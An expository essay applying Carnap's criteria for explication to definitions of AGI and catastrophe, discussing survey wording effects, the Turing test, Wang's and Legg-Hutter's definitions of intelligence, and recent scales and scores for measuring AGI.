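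The content figures don't show this difference. In the ordinary sense, "there will be a catastrophe" definitely rules out 5 histories, and up to 8 if the speaker decides that none of the borderline cases count. B rules out 6, which is within this range, but some of those 6 are the wrong ones. A comparison of content therefore needs the list of cases beside it.

Widening A to cover all three borderline histories lowers the content of the prediction from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises the content of its denial from 0.3 to 0.5. The contents of a statement and its denial always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. A campaigner can therefore make a warning more likely to be true by defining "catastrophe" broadly, a company can do the same for a reassurance by defining it narrowly, and both may turn out to be right under their own definitions.

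Nobody can list the real possible futures of AI, let alone agree on their weights. Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked only with very simple artificial languages and expected their results to be of limited use for languages rich enough for science. Some definitions can still be compared without weights. If every history that fits A also fits the widened version, a prediction using A has at least as much content as one using the widened version. Comparing A with B does depend on the weights. If the three non-cases that B covers had almost no weight, the prediction using B would have more content than the one using A.

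### Which conclusions still follow

People care about AGI mostly because of what they think will follow from it, as in "AGI will arrive, so most jobs will go." If AGI means a machine that can do any intellectual work as well as the best people in each field, and do it cheaply, that conclusion is plausible without much further argument. But if a company defines AGI as a system that scores above 90% on a certain set of tests, one must also show that such a system can do most jobs, that it costs less than the people doing them, and that employers will be willing and legally allowed to use it. The conclusion that most jobs will go is an example of a bridge inference, which people draw from the old term and which needs a fresh argument under the new definition.

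One can test for lost bridge inferences by listing the conclusions people usually draw from the old claim and trying to derive each one from the new definition alone. If a conclusion doesn't follow, one can write down the missing premise and ask what evidence there is for it.

The measure of content can show how much the missing premise adds. Suppose that a system passes the company's tests in 6 of another ten equally weighted histories, and that most jobs disappear in only 3 of those 6. "A system will pass the tests" then has content 0.4, and "A system will pass the tests and most jobs will disappear" has content 0.7. The missing premise, "if a system passes the tests, most jobs will disappear", rules out the 3 histories in which a system passes but most jobs remain, so its content is 0.3, the difference between the other two. Carnap and Bar-Hillel proved that the content a second statement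 adds to a first always equals the content of "if the first, then the second".

The company could instead make the loss of most jobs part of its definition of AGI. The inference from AGI to job loss would then be trivial, but "AGI will arrive" would have content 0.7, and the company would need evidence for all of that content before announcing that AGI was here. Changing the definition can change which step of the argument needs the evidence, but it can't remove the need for it.

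In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) reached a compatible result. The paper used six approaches to defining AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance. It remained undecided under an economic definition, which would have required evidence that AI was replacing human labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another assessor might disagree about some of them, but it seems clear that test results alone can't settle the economic question.

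The same test works for "catastrophe". The argument "This system could cause a catastrophe, so governments should ban it" is persuasive if "catastrophe" means the end of humanity. If it means 100 deaths, the argument needs another premise, because governments allow air travel even though crashes occasionally kill more than 100 people at once.

Some inferences become easier. Under the company's definition, anyone who has seen the test results can conclude that AGI has arrived, which nobody could do with the vague word. An explication usually gains some inferences and loses others, and whether it is an improvement depends on which ones its users need.

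### Do people notice the wording?

Surveys suggest that people's answers depend on the wording of a definition, rather than only on some shared idea behind it, so these differences matter more than they otherwise would. It is hard to say which words people react to.

The best-known evidence is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). About 15% of those contacted took part. The survey's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still useful because random groups of respondents answered different versions of similar questions.

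One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included instructions to ignore any advantage of simply being human, as in serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

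Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls, so the exact years shouldn't be taken too seriously. But different curves are unlikely to account for the 69-year gap between the two forecasts.

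If occupations consist of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so machines should be no more likely to reach the first milestone by 2047 than the second. The respondents' forecasts implied the opposite. Earlier surveys had the same pattern. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2016 forecasts reached 50% after about 45 years for high-level machine intelligence, but only after 122 years for full automation of labour.

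The definitions may not explain the whole gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents answered others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people considered physical work only when they read "occupations", or took the question to be about adoption despite the instruction. A later review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), makes this last mistake when it describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

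Even with a single definition, forecasts depended heavily on the form of the question. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence after 17 years among respondents who were given a probability and asked for the year, but after 34 years among those who were given a year and asked for the probability.

The survey also had three versions of a question about extinction and disempowerment. No respondent saw more than one.

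| "What probability do you put on ..." | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| the same outcome, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| the same as the first row, but within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about control describes a narrower event, since losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could lead to this outcome. Yet it got higher answers, as it had in 2022, when the two medians were the same. Perhaps a specific mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. The effect is modest, however, and Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent. They mention a much larger effect in a related study, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from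 AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other unlikely events.

All three versions join extinction and disempowerment with "or". One researcher might answer 30% because she thinks humanity might die out, and another because he thinks people might live comfortably under the rule of machines. So these answers don't show how likely AI researchers think extinction is. The answers also differed far more from person to person than from version to version. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the question about AI advances ran from 0% to 70%. Some of this spread may come from different ideas of what "severe disempowerment" means, but the survey can't show how much.

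Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing their training data, including published surveys. Their agreement doesn't mean that they have found a clearer meaning in the words.

### Comparing surveys

A shared label doesn't make the results of two surveys comparable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that defined "HLMI", or human-level machine intelligence, as machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, even if they weren't cheaper. In the 2023 survey, the same abbreviation meant machines that could do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers.

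There are newer surveys than the one from 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. For AGI forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

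- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the survey's panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median forecast for the year was 2050.

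The similarity between this result and the earlier survey's 2047 does not show that expert opinion barely moved in two and a half years, because the questions and respondents differed. The 2023 question included physical tasks and required machines to be cheaper than people. The 2026 question left out physical work, allowed a much higher cost, and concerned when a panel would agree rather than when the technology would be feasible. The 2026 panel also included economists and policy researchers. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary gives another definition, in which the system must outperform the best humans on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.

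The allowance for cost also weakens the inference about jobs. A system could count as AGI in the 2026 survey while costing five times as much as the people it outperformed, and most employers would have little reason to replace those people.

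## How have Carnap's criteria been applied to intelligence and AGI?

### Replacing a question with a test

In 1950, the year Carnap's book came out, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of how well a machine could do in an imitation game. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen player and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Turing argued that if the answer to the original question depended on how people normally use "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he found absurd. He thought the new question was closely related to the old one, but he expected people to disagree about whether the substitution was appropriate.

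Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, reads Turing's test as a step before defining intelligence. He sees it mainly as an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for a thought experiment that draws out people's intuitions and may change them. Many readers have instead taken the test as an operational definition, on which being intelligent simply means passing it. But Turing said he did not want to define thinking, and he accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail. Ludwig Wittgenstein had said that "a machine thinks" seems nonsensical, like asking whether the number 3 has a colour. But a reader who can imagine a machine discussing any subject as flexibly as a person does has already accepted that a thinking machine is conceivable, even if nobody ever builds one.

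Turing's earlier work on computation was much closer to an explication in Carnap's sense. Mathematicians had an informal notion of what someone can calculate by following a fixed method. Ignoring practical limits, Turing narrowed this to what a person could do with pencil and paper by following a finite set of instructions without ingenuity. He then defined it exactly in terms of an abstract machine. In 1950 he had no comparable theory of intelligence, and Miłkowski concludes that he wanted the test to show that such a theory was worth looking for.

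As a finished explicatum, the Turing test would do poorly on Carnap's criteria. It is not very exact, because different judges may reach different verdicts on the same machine. Turing accepted this, writing that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. The test has not been very fruitful as a measure either. Researchers can't easily break it into parts or use it to measure partial progress, and Miłkowski says this is why most people working on language technology ignored it. These weaknesses don't matter much if Turing's aim was to show that the word "intelligent" could apply to machines at all.

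There is some evidence that Turing meant his test as a definition. Miłkowski ran 185,052 words of Turing's writing through software that finds words used in similar contexts. The words closest to "definition" were "test" and "example", and Miłkowski concedes that the Turing test "comes very close to being an operational definition". But Turing also wrote of testing a mathematical proof, and of testing a theory of how organisms grow by running a simulation, so he didn't use "test" only for experiments that fix what a word means. A peer reviewer of Miłkowski's first draft objected that the closeness of two words in such an analysis can't show what Turing considered important. Turing's own denial that he was giving a definition seems better evidence.

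### A definition for AI researchers

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, applied Carnap's four criteria directly to intelligence. Wang distinguished a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which specifies what a research group is trying to build. Wang wanted a working definition and adapted the criteria to that purpose.

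Similarity requires the definition of intelligence to apply to an ordinary person, allow for intelligent animals, machines and extraterrestrials, and exclude a program that merely sorts a list. Exactness requires it to draw a sharp boundary or give a way to determine degrees of intelligence, without using words as vague as "mind" or "consciousness". Fruitfulness requires it to help researchers decide which features of the human mind they need to reproduce and which they can ignore. Wang values simplicity because simpler concepts are easier to use.

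Wang changed the fruitfulness criterion most. A definition could meet Wang's version by giving engineers a clear goal, even if it led to none of the general laws that Carnap had in mind. Wang also chooses between definitions by a weighted sum of their scores on the four criteria, with weights that each researcher sets subjectively, whereas Carnap ranked simplicity below the other three.

Wang then sorted the existing definitions by the respect in which a machine has to resemble a human being.

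| Kind of definition | What has to be similar | Main difficulty, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and outputs, as in a simulated brain | It covers only human intelligence |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs, as in Turing's test | Human behaviour also depends on human biology and culture |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | It is unclear why these problems need intelligence and others don't |
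| Function | How a system gets from a problem to a solution when it plans, learns or reasons | Researchers develop the functions separately and then struggle to combine them |
| Principle | How a system's whole experience leads to its whole course of action | Many researchers doubt that there is such a principle |

Wang compares these definitions to views of one mountain from different sides. Each leads to its own research goal, and progress towards one goal need not bring the others any closer. Wang disagrees with the idea that they describe parts of intelligence that researchers will eventually put together.

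Wang's own definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", belongs to the last kind. Knowledge and resources are insufficient when a system has limited processing power and must respond in time to new tasks that can arrive at any moment and be about anything. Adaptation means using past experience to deal with such tasks during the system's own lifetime. The system only has to try to adapt, because a reasonable adjustment can still fail if the future differs from the past.

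An ordinary program has no intelligence on this definition, however useful it is, because it always follows the same predetermined procedure. IQ tests are also a poor measure of intelligence in machines. People start with fairly similar innate abilities, so someone who solves more problems has probably learned better. But a programmer can build a machine that does well on an IQ test and can learn nothing else.

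The choice of definition also affects claims about superintelligence. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, Wang thinks machines may inevitably become more intelligent than people, since their set keeps growing while ours stays roughly the same. But if intelligence is a principle that people have understood well enough to program, a machine may be far more powerful than people while still following a principle they understand. Wang concludes that this second definition rules out a superintelligence beyond human comprehension. Any claim that powerful machines are safe would need a separate argument, because a system that can solve far more problems than people can might be just as dangerous under either definition.

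Wang's definition is less exact than it looks. It requires a system to adapt within its lifetime but does not specify how long the results have to last. For example, a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training can make good use of what it reads during a conversation, but it adapts for an hour and then loses what it learned.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a rival definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their mathematical model assumes unlimited computing power. Wang admires the definition's exactness and simplicity but finds problems with its similarity and fruitfulness, partly because people don't usually call it intelligent to go through every possibility and pick the best. Which definition comes out ahead depends heavily on how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose someone gave Legg and Hutter's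 definition 3 points each for exactness and simplicity and 1 each for similarity and fruitfulness, and gave Wang's the reverse. With equal weights, both would score 8, so a mathematician who cared slightly more about exactness and a psychologist who cared slightly more about similarity would choose different definitions.

### The commentaries on Wang

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which had published the article, followed it with commentaries in 2020. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) thought the definition scored well on all four criteria, but described two kinds of intelligent system that it seems to leave out.

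Crosby and Shevlin's Resilient Expert has so much knowledge, and so many ways of solving each problem, that it never runs short. Bees come close to this when they navigate, using landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days, and a record of their own speed and direction. A Fragile Genius might be a composer who writes magnificent symphonies but can't reliably get dressed or find food. Crosby and Shevlin think that most of us are fragile geniuses, since few people could feed or shelter themselves without modern society, but that modern life doesn't demand less intelligence. They recommend giving success at complex tasks a larger role in the definition.

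The Resilient Expert is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Wang defines intelligence as a capacity, so an expert that could adapt if its knowledge ran out might still count as intelligent, even if its knowledge never does run out. The definition would clearly exclude only an expert that would be helpless without that knowledge, and people would less obviously call such a system intelligent. The composer is a stronger counterexample, because the weakness shows up in everyday life. Wang might reply that composing a symphony also takes adaptation, but then the definition needs a way to weigh adaptability in one area against another.

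A definition can do well on similarity even if it excludes some intelligent systems, because Carnap required it to match the existing concept only in most cases.

Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang's definition defines only intelligence, not AI, and is really a theory of what intelligence is. An explication can't avoid theory altogether. Zoologists, for example, chose "piscis" because of what they had learned about animals. But the objection would be serious if people used the definition to decide which work belongs to the field, because researchers who reject the theory would no longer count as doing AI. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, asked for a wider definition. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, called Wang's wording highly compact but put a longer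 version in the title.

### Do authors favour their own definitions?

Stone also pointed out that the article argued for a research project along with the definition. The project is NARS, a reasoning system that Wang has developed since the 1990s. Wang considers a definition fruitful if it gives research good guidance. Wang had published the definition in 1995 and built NARS around it, so it is not surprising that it gives NARS good guidance. A group working on brain simulation could apply the same criterion and prefer a structural definition. Wang is fairly open about this, and concludes that no working definition of AI is correct, although some are better than others.

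Another comparison raises the same problem. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, took over the four criteria from Wang to find a definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI systems. Chen considered six candidates, which define intelligence as

- what IQ tests measure,
- the ability to solve complex problems,
- the ability to maximise reward,
- adaptation to an environment,
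- efficient learning, or
- the ability to predict.

Chen found that prediction explains a great deal and is practical to test, but doesn't adequately explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. So Chen proposed a seventh definition, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. Chen concluded that this is the most satisfactory definition for comparing humans with AI.

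The procedure almost guarantees this result. Chen chose the purpose and the candidates, judged them, and then designed a new candidate to fix the main fault of a promising one. This is a good way to improve a concept, but the same comparison can't also serve as an independent test of the improvement. The result would be more convincing if other people scored all seven definitions, or if the new one sensibly classified a list of cases written beforehand.

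Chen's readings of the criteria may also affect the outcome. Chen takes exactness to require that the words in a definition mean the same thing for people and machines. "Memory" fails this test because we can add memory to a computer but not to a person, while "arithmetic calculation" passes. "Benefit" seems closer to "memory". People benefit from food, money and friendship, whereas what benefits a program seems to depend on the goal its designers gave it. The ability to benefit can also depend on circumstances. A prisoner and an investor may predict a rise in share prices equally well, but only the investor can make money from it. We wouldn't normally say that this makes the investor more intelligent.

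Chen judges fruitfulness by signs such as testability, and admits that only future research can show whether a definition is fruitful. A score for fruitfulness is therefore a forecast, and an author is likely to be optimistic about a definition they have just proposed.

Chen also wants "more intelligent" to have one meaning, whether we are comparing two people or two AI systems. Carnap made progress on probability by giving up the search for a single meaning and splitting the concept in two. Requiring a single definition of intelligence rules out that solution before any definitions are scored.

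### Scoring definitions of AGI

Aguilera Briones avoided part of this problem by proposing a way to evaluate definitions of AGI without adding another one. The framework, called DAF-AGI, is for adjudication. A good definition should let competent, independent evaluators settle whether a given system is AGI, even if the companies involved would prefer a different answer. Aguilera Briones translated Carnap's criteria into five that suit this function, and scored each as high, partial or low:

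1. *Testability.* Could competent people agree on the result of a test? A definition that no system could fail is useless for this purpose.
2. *Generality.* Does AGI require breadth across very different areas, which a company can't narrow after seeing its results?
3. *Autonomy.* Is it clear whether the system has to set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts? Either answer can get a high score.
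4. *Reference standard.* Which people, or what other standard, does the system have to match?
5. *Stability.* Will a verdict under this definition still be comparable with another one years later?

Generality and the reference standard represent similarity to the everyday concept. Testability, autonomy and the reference standard represent exactness. Stability and a separate audit of who controls the definition represent fruitfulness. Simplicity is not scored, but it is Aguilera Briones's reason for using only three levels and not adding up the scores.

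Aguilera Briones applied the criteria to one example from each of five families of definitions, and to the view that there should be no single definition.

| AGI as ... | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outperforming people at tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| doing most valuable work | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
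| a position on a scale of performance and breadth | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| matching an educated adult's whole range of mental abilities | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| learning new skills efficiently | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| a contested idea with no single definition | low | – | – | – | – |

No family scores high on stability. For example, a well-known test of skill learning was openly replaced with a harder version, and scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The last two families scored on every criterion have identical scores, although one concerns the abilities a system has and the other concerns how efficiently it gains new ones. The framework can show that both are fairly suitable for adjudication, but it gives no basis for choosing between them.

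These criteria also differ from Carnap's. If a concept gives the same verdicts over time, Aguilera Briones counts that stability towards its fruitfulness, even if the concept supports no interesting generalisations. None of the five scores directly measures how well a definition fits clear cases, either. Suppose someone defined AGI as a system that, when prompted, can name every capital city, play fifty board games and translate between a hundred languages better than 90% of adults. If nobody changed the list, this definition could plausibly score high on all five criteria, though few people would accept it.

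The audit covers who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones records these facts without scoring them, because having an interest in a definition doesn't make it bad. The audit applies to particular cases, not whole families. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by economically valuable work. The company wrote the definition and could gain by announcing AGI, which may attract investors, or by denying it, which may avoid regulation. The charter does not assign anyone to certify the result.

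The framework also explains why systems that outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks may count as AGI under one definition but not another. The systems of 2025 failed the definition that requires the adult's whole range of abilities because they had serious gaps, particularly in storing long-term memories. They could meet the task-based definition if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. Aguilera Briones argues that the claim that such systems are AGI is persuasive partly because it combines the easier test, based on tasks, with a more demanding-sounding comparison to a well-educated adult. Someone might object that a machine that can already do most of the adult's job shouldn't have to match the adult's memory. Aguilera Briones considers this objection legitimate, but sees it as an argument for adopting a particular definition, which its supporters should make openly.

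These verdicts show how the method works more than they settle the question. The evidence behind them predates the much stronger systems of late 2026, and no second scorer has checked whether other people applying the rules would get the same results. Regrouping the definitions as a check gave a similar answer, but the same author designed the new groups, which kept the distinction between performance and underlying ability that the result depends on.

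Aguilera Briones also considers the objection that the framework would fail its own audit because its author has a professional interest in its success. Aguilera Briones replies that the framework isn't used to decide whether any system is AGI, that its author's interests are disclosed, and that others can contest the criteria. This reasonably answers the charge of inconsistency, but disclosing an interest doesn't replace having a second person do the scoring.

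### The same criteria for other purposes

The scores also depend on choosing adjudication as the definition's function. Aguilera Briones names three other functions that would weight the criteria differently. For coordination, people with different interests only need a shared vocabulary, so they can tolerate a good deal of vagueness. Forecasters need a concept tied to measurable trends, even if it would make a poor public standard. A definition for early warning has to trigger protective action in time, so its users should accept some false alarms that would be unacceptable in a contract dispute.

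The same evidence could easily justify taking precautions but not declaring that AGI has arrived. Suppose that taking precautions before they are needed does 1 unit of harm, and failing to take them once AGI has arrived does 100. If *p* is the probability that it has arrived, precautions are worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/101 (about 1%). But an arbitrator who considers a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" equally bad should declare that AGI has arrived only if *p* is above 50%.

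A definition that does badly in the table may therefore be useful elsewhere. Definitions based on outperforming people at tasks score lowest of the five families, largely because a company can choose tasks that suit its system. If a safety agency chose the tasks instead and fixed them in advance, outperforming people on many of them could be a sensible reason to examine a system more closely, even if the system later turned out not to be very general.

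## How good are definitions of AGI based on ability?

Many definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do or how well it can learn, regardless of whether anyone pays for its work. They range from a formula that nobody can calculate to a set of tests adapted from the ones psychologists give people. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang described GPT-6 Astra as AGI in September 2026. These definitions lead to different conclusions about whether it is, and some lead to no conclusion.

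### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and took their common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

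- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. Its rewards define the agent's goal.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, given enough time, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

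Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple environment adds 1/16 to its score. A specialist that earns all the possible reward in the complex one and nothing in the simple one adds only 1/1,024.

This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, has very low universal intelligence. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it could exploit regularities in many simple environments. A program that looks two steps ahead would do better still. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then get a larger one by sliding down. Over two turns, climbing and sliding yields more than five times the reward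 of resting, but an agent that considers only its next reward never climbs except by chance.

Simple environments get more weight to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits these numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next number. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

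No program can compute K in every case, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with the definition of a random sequence. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity, and nobody can check for every possible regularity. In practice, people run many statistical tests. But if they defined "random" as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Intelligence tests have the same weakness, since a developer can build a system to pass any fixed set of them.

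People can also prove theorems about a quantity they can't calculate, and Carnap expected logical concepts to be fruitful in this way. The agent with the highest possible score is a theoretical one called AIXI, which considers every environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in every environment where a general agent could achieve this. But Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward.

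The formula is very exact, but it leaves open the choice of programming language, or more precisely of what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. This choice affects the length of the shortest program. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, chess would be among the simplest environments and Deep Blue would get a high score. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple, but they had no elegant way to single one out. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that a suitable choice can make any software agent optimal.

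It is unclear how similar the measure is to ordinary usage. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses, and Legg and Hutter concede that people may not score much higher than some machine-learning programs. If so, the measure would misjudge one of the clearest cases of general intelligence. It also sets no threshold for AGI, so "AGI has arrived" has no meaning under this definition until somebody picks one. Even a very high score wouldn't show that a machine was useful to people, because the measure weights environments by their simplicity, not by whether anyone cares about them.

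### A scale instead of a threshold

Legg later helped develop a more practical proposal at Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

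| Level | Standard on most tasks | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | none |
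| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold | none |

A calculator is narrow and at level 0. A general system need not do physical work, but it must be able to learn new skills. It also need not be deployed, because a legal ban on deployment would not make it less capable.

The scale helps assess the claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that these models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so he suspects that mastering language leads to much broader abilities. He treats the level of ability as a separate matter. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but think it has to come with adequate performance, which a model that writes code unreliably lacks. They classify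 the models Agüera y Arcas had in mind as Emerging AGI and say that Competent AGI is probably the best match for many existing definitions of AGI.

People who disagree about whether ChatGPT was AGI in 2023 may still agree about its level. Every Expert system is also Competent, but not the reverse, so a forecast of Expert AGI by 2030 rules out more than a forecast of Competent AGI by then. Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI already exists, so a forecast that it will exist by 2030 rules out almost nothing.

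The scale's percentiles make it look more exact than it is. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many of them make a system general. The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and at the 10th percentile on the other 40. It is Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent AGI if "most" means at least 80.

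Systems are also still classed as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this. Their scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. This would distinguish a system that can do thirty kinds of work from one that can do three thousand, but somebody still has to decide how to count kinds of work.

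DeepMind has since moved from assigning a system a single level to giving it a profile of ten scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, evaluators would give the same private tasks to the system and a large sample of people, under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people the system beat.

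This proposal compares systems with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, most of whom can't program. To be Competent at programming under the 2023 scale, a system has to match the median programmer. A system could therefore beat the median person in this sample on all ten faculties without being Competent AGI. Burnell and colleagues think a system that scored below the median on one or more faculties would probably struggle with some real-world work, but they say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to practical performance. Good tests were also missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

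### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and publishes scores. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by finding which tests the same people tend to do well on. Ten abilities each contribute up to 10 points to an AGI score, and a system that scores 100 is AGI.

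| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
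| Long-term memory storage | recall the ending of yesterday's story | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | react quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now out of date, but other researchers still use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) took its figures for AI from the 2025 paper and grouped eight of the ten abilities into two dimensions, leaving out vision and hearing. This is modest evidence of the concept's fruitfulness, since other people could build it into their model.

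The definition is more exact than the DeepMind scale because it describes particular tasks and how many points each group is worth. Evaluators still have to judge the answers themselves, and may supplement the examples with whatever tests are best at the time. Adding tests makes it harder for a developer to train a system on the exact questions, but two evaluators could easily choose different tests. Aguilera Briones, who otherwise rated this family of definitions fairly highly, also found it unclear whether a system may wait for a prompt.

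Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on storing memories would get 9 points for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also proposes an alternative to a simple average. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores together and taking the tenth root, instead of using a simple average, would lower its total from 57% to zero, because it scored zero on storing memories.

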